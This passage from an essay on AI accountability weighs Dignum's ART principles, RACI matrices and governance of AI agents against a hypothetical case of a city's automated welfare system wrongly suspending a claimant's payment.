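ART cannot change the facts that determine whether the culpability gap closes. If the trial report showed that conflicting dates of birth were the most common cause of wrong flags, and the head of benefits signed off the program anyway to save two weeks, she is culpable, and her signature on the report proves it. But suppose the trial had found no such conflicts. She knew that about 60 flags a month would be wrong and expected objections to catch 50 of them, leaving ten wrongful suspensions, compared with the 25 payments a month that caseworkers had wrongly stopped by hand. She then has a good defence, the clerk made a small slip, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for Rosa's bounced rent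 payment.

### A documented chain may contain no culprit

A critic of ART can therefore say that the city could document the role of everyone in the chain of responsibility, from the payroll clerk to the head of benefits, and still find nobody to blame. Dignum observes that this chain is getting longer, which may only mean that more people each contribute a little.

The best reply is that ART is meant to provide explanations and people who take charge, and Rosa got both. It was never meant to produce culprits. The records also help the ombudsman judge whether the head of benefits made a blameless mistake or a careless one.

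But naming everyone in a chain can leave a victim with too many people to ask, which is the problem Kiener raised. Cranefield and Oren describe a tool managers use for this, the RACI matrix, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. Several people may be responsible for doing the work, but only one is accountable, and that person has the authority to say yes or no. In the city, the caseworkers would be responsible for answering objections, and the head of benefits would be accountable for the replies. The rule works only if the accountable person has real authority, because a head of benefits who could not refuse a new version would just be a scapegoat.

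### The words overlap

Comparing ART with RACI also shows how much the meanings of these terms vary. In RACI, "responsible" means doing the work, and the accountable party is always a person. ART often assigns accountability to a system and extends responsibility to everyone from the manufacturer to the user. Dignum's journal article even counts a system's ability to answer for its decisions as responsibility, although she defines accountability very similarly.

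She is not unusual in this. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. According to slides from the University of Edinburgh, a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics counted accountability and responsibility as a single principle. Teachers of ART also interpret accountability in different ways. In one version of the Edinburgh slides, the system explains and justifies its decision to users, while in another, accountability requires a moral or legal agent, such as the people who design or deploy the algorithm.

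The overlap between the terms does little harm once designers have written requirements. City staff can meet a five-day deadline without knowing whether it belongs under accountability or responsibility. The overlap does more harm before the requirements are written, when a company can claim to satisfy the principle because its chatbot gives reasons. Designers can avoid this by requiring that the system explain its decisions and that a person answer for them.

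### A principle without enforcement

An organisation that ignores ART faces no consequences. Many governments have adopted frameworks for responsible AI, but the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) finds that many of these are unenforceable, weakly implemented and disconnected from the institutions that would protect people. Yorke-Smith makes a related complaint about Dignum's 2019 book. He thinks a book about principles can hardly be expected to give practical details, but that case studies would have helped. The book also declares that "we are all responsible for responsible AI", but when a duty belongs to everyone, each person can easily leave it to someone else.

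Dignum has asked for more than principles. At Geneva she called for regulation that would make designers take values such as privacy into account, and in her book she names regulation, certification and codes of conduct as ways to turn principles into action. In a keynote talk, *Responsible AI and Autonomous Agents* (Dignum, 2025), she gave a central place to regulators and institutional oversight, and argued that responsible governance helps innovation by earning public trust. Rosa would need an ombudsman even if such governance slowed innovation.

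Some requirements are also self-enforcing. The city's payment software keeps paying while an objection is open, so an office that misses its deadline loses money even if nobody sues. A legislature could require every welfare office to use this arrangement, whereas a law that merely told offices to be accountable would achieve little.

### Roles and norms for AI agents

Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, apply these concerns to AI agents and find that few governance frameworks clearly specify who is responsible for an agent's actions, how to audit its decisions or when a person should step in. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, write that the law is still unprepared for the arrival of agents, and that people cannot simply undo an agent's mistakes.

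Dignum and Dignum argue that the older field of multi-agent systems already has some of the tools. One is an architecture that stores an agent's beliefs, goals and committed plans separately. If the city's program worked this way, an investigator could find the false belief that Rosa earned €3,300 and see that everything else followed from it. They say the parts that led to a decision are hard to separate in an agent that runs on a language model.

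Another tool is a language in which each type of message has a fixed meaning. Dignum and Dignum imagine someone who wants to avoid a visitor and has her agent ask the host's agent when the visitor arrives. She wants the host's agent to look up the time rather than ask the visitor and explain who wants to know. Older systems can use a different message type for each of these requests, while a language model has to infer the difference from the wording. The message type also gives an investigator evidence of what the sender authorised.

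They suggest starting with a traditional agent and using language models for particular parts. In the city's case, a model might read payslips while a fixed program checks that the name, tax number and date of birth agree. This division of labour seems sensible, but they argue for it from examples and do not test it against an agent built on a language model alone. Explicit rules can also be bad, as Robodebt's averaging rule was.

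They also warn against treating norms as mere constraints. A norm's importance becomes clear when someone has a good reason to break it, such as a driver who speeds because his partner is about to give birth. This complicates the city's list of requirements. A caseworker might have good reason to restore a payment before the paperwork is complete, because the claimant is about to lose her home. Software that forbids this prevents the caseworker from using her judgement, but if the software allows it, a tester can no longer treat every departure from the rule as a failure. The city could let the caseworker override the rule and record why, so that she can answer for the decision later.

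Cranefield and Oren ask what it would take for software agents to give and demand accounts themselves. In their hypothetical example, a robot delivers supplies hours late after an earthquake, and wounded people get worse. When a human operator questions it, the robot explains that a rule stopped it from requesting a new aerial survey because its map was only two hours old. The operator changes the rule and tells the drones to postpone maintenance so they can map more often. Several drones then break down, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator had not consulted a technician. The robots' accounts are useful, but the operator still has to justify the decision to postpone maintenance.

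In 2026 Dignum has mostly argued against treating AI as inevitable. Her slides for *Responsible AI* (Dignum, 2026) attribute AI's outcomes to design choices, data, incentives and governance. In *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (Umeå University, 2026), an interview about *The AI Paradox*, she says that AI reflects decisions about whose interests come first and which trade-offs people accept. She told the Carnegie Council that AI is unlike the weather because people build it and could choose not to. She added that systems based on rules, plans and causes have their own problems but are more transparent and easier to govern than those based on data.

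This challenges Matthias's premise that society will not give up learning machines. He may be right about machines that read scans, but comparing two dates of birth does not require a learning machine. The city could also have kept every payment running until a caseworker had looked at the file. Whoever decided against that should be among the people who answer to Rosa.
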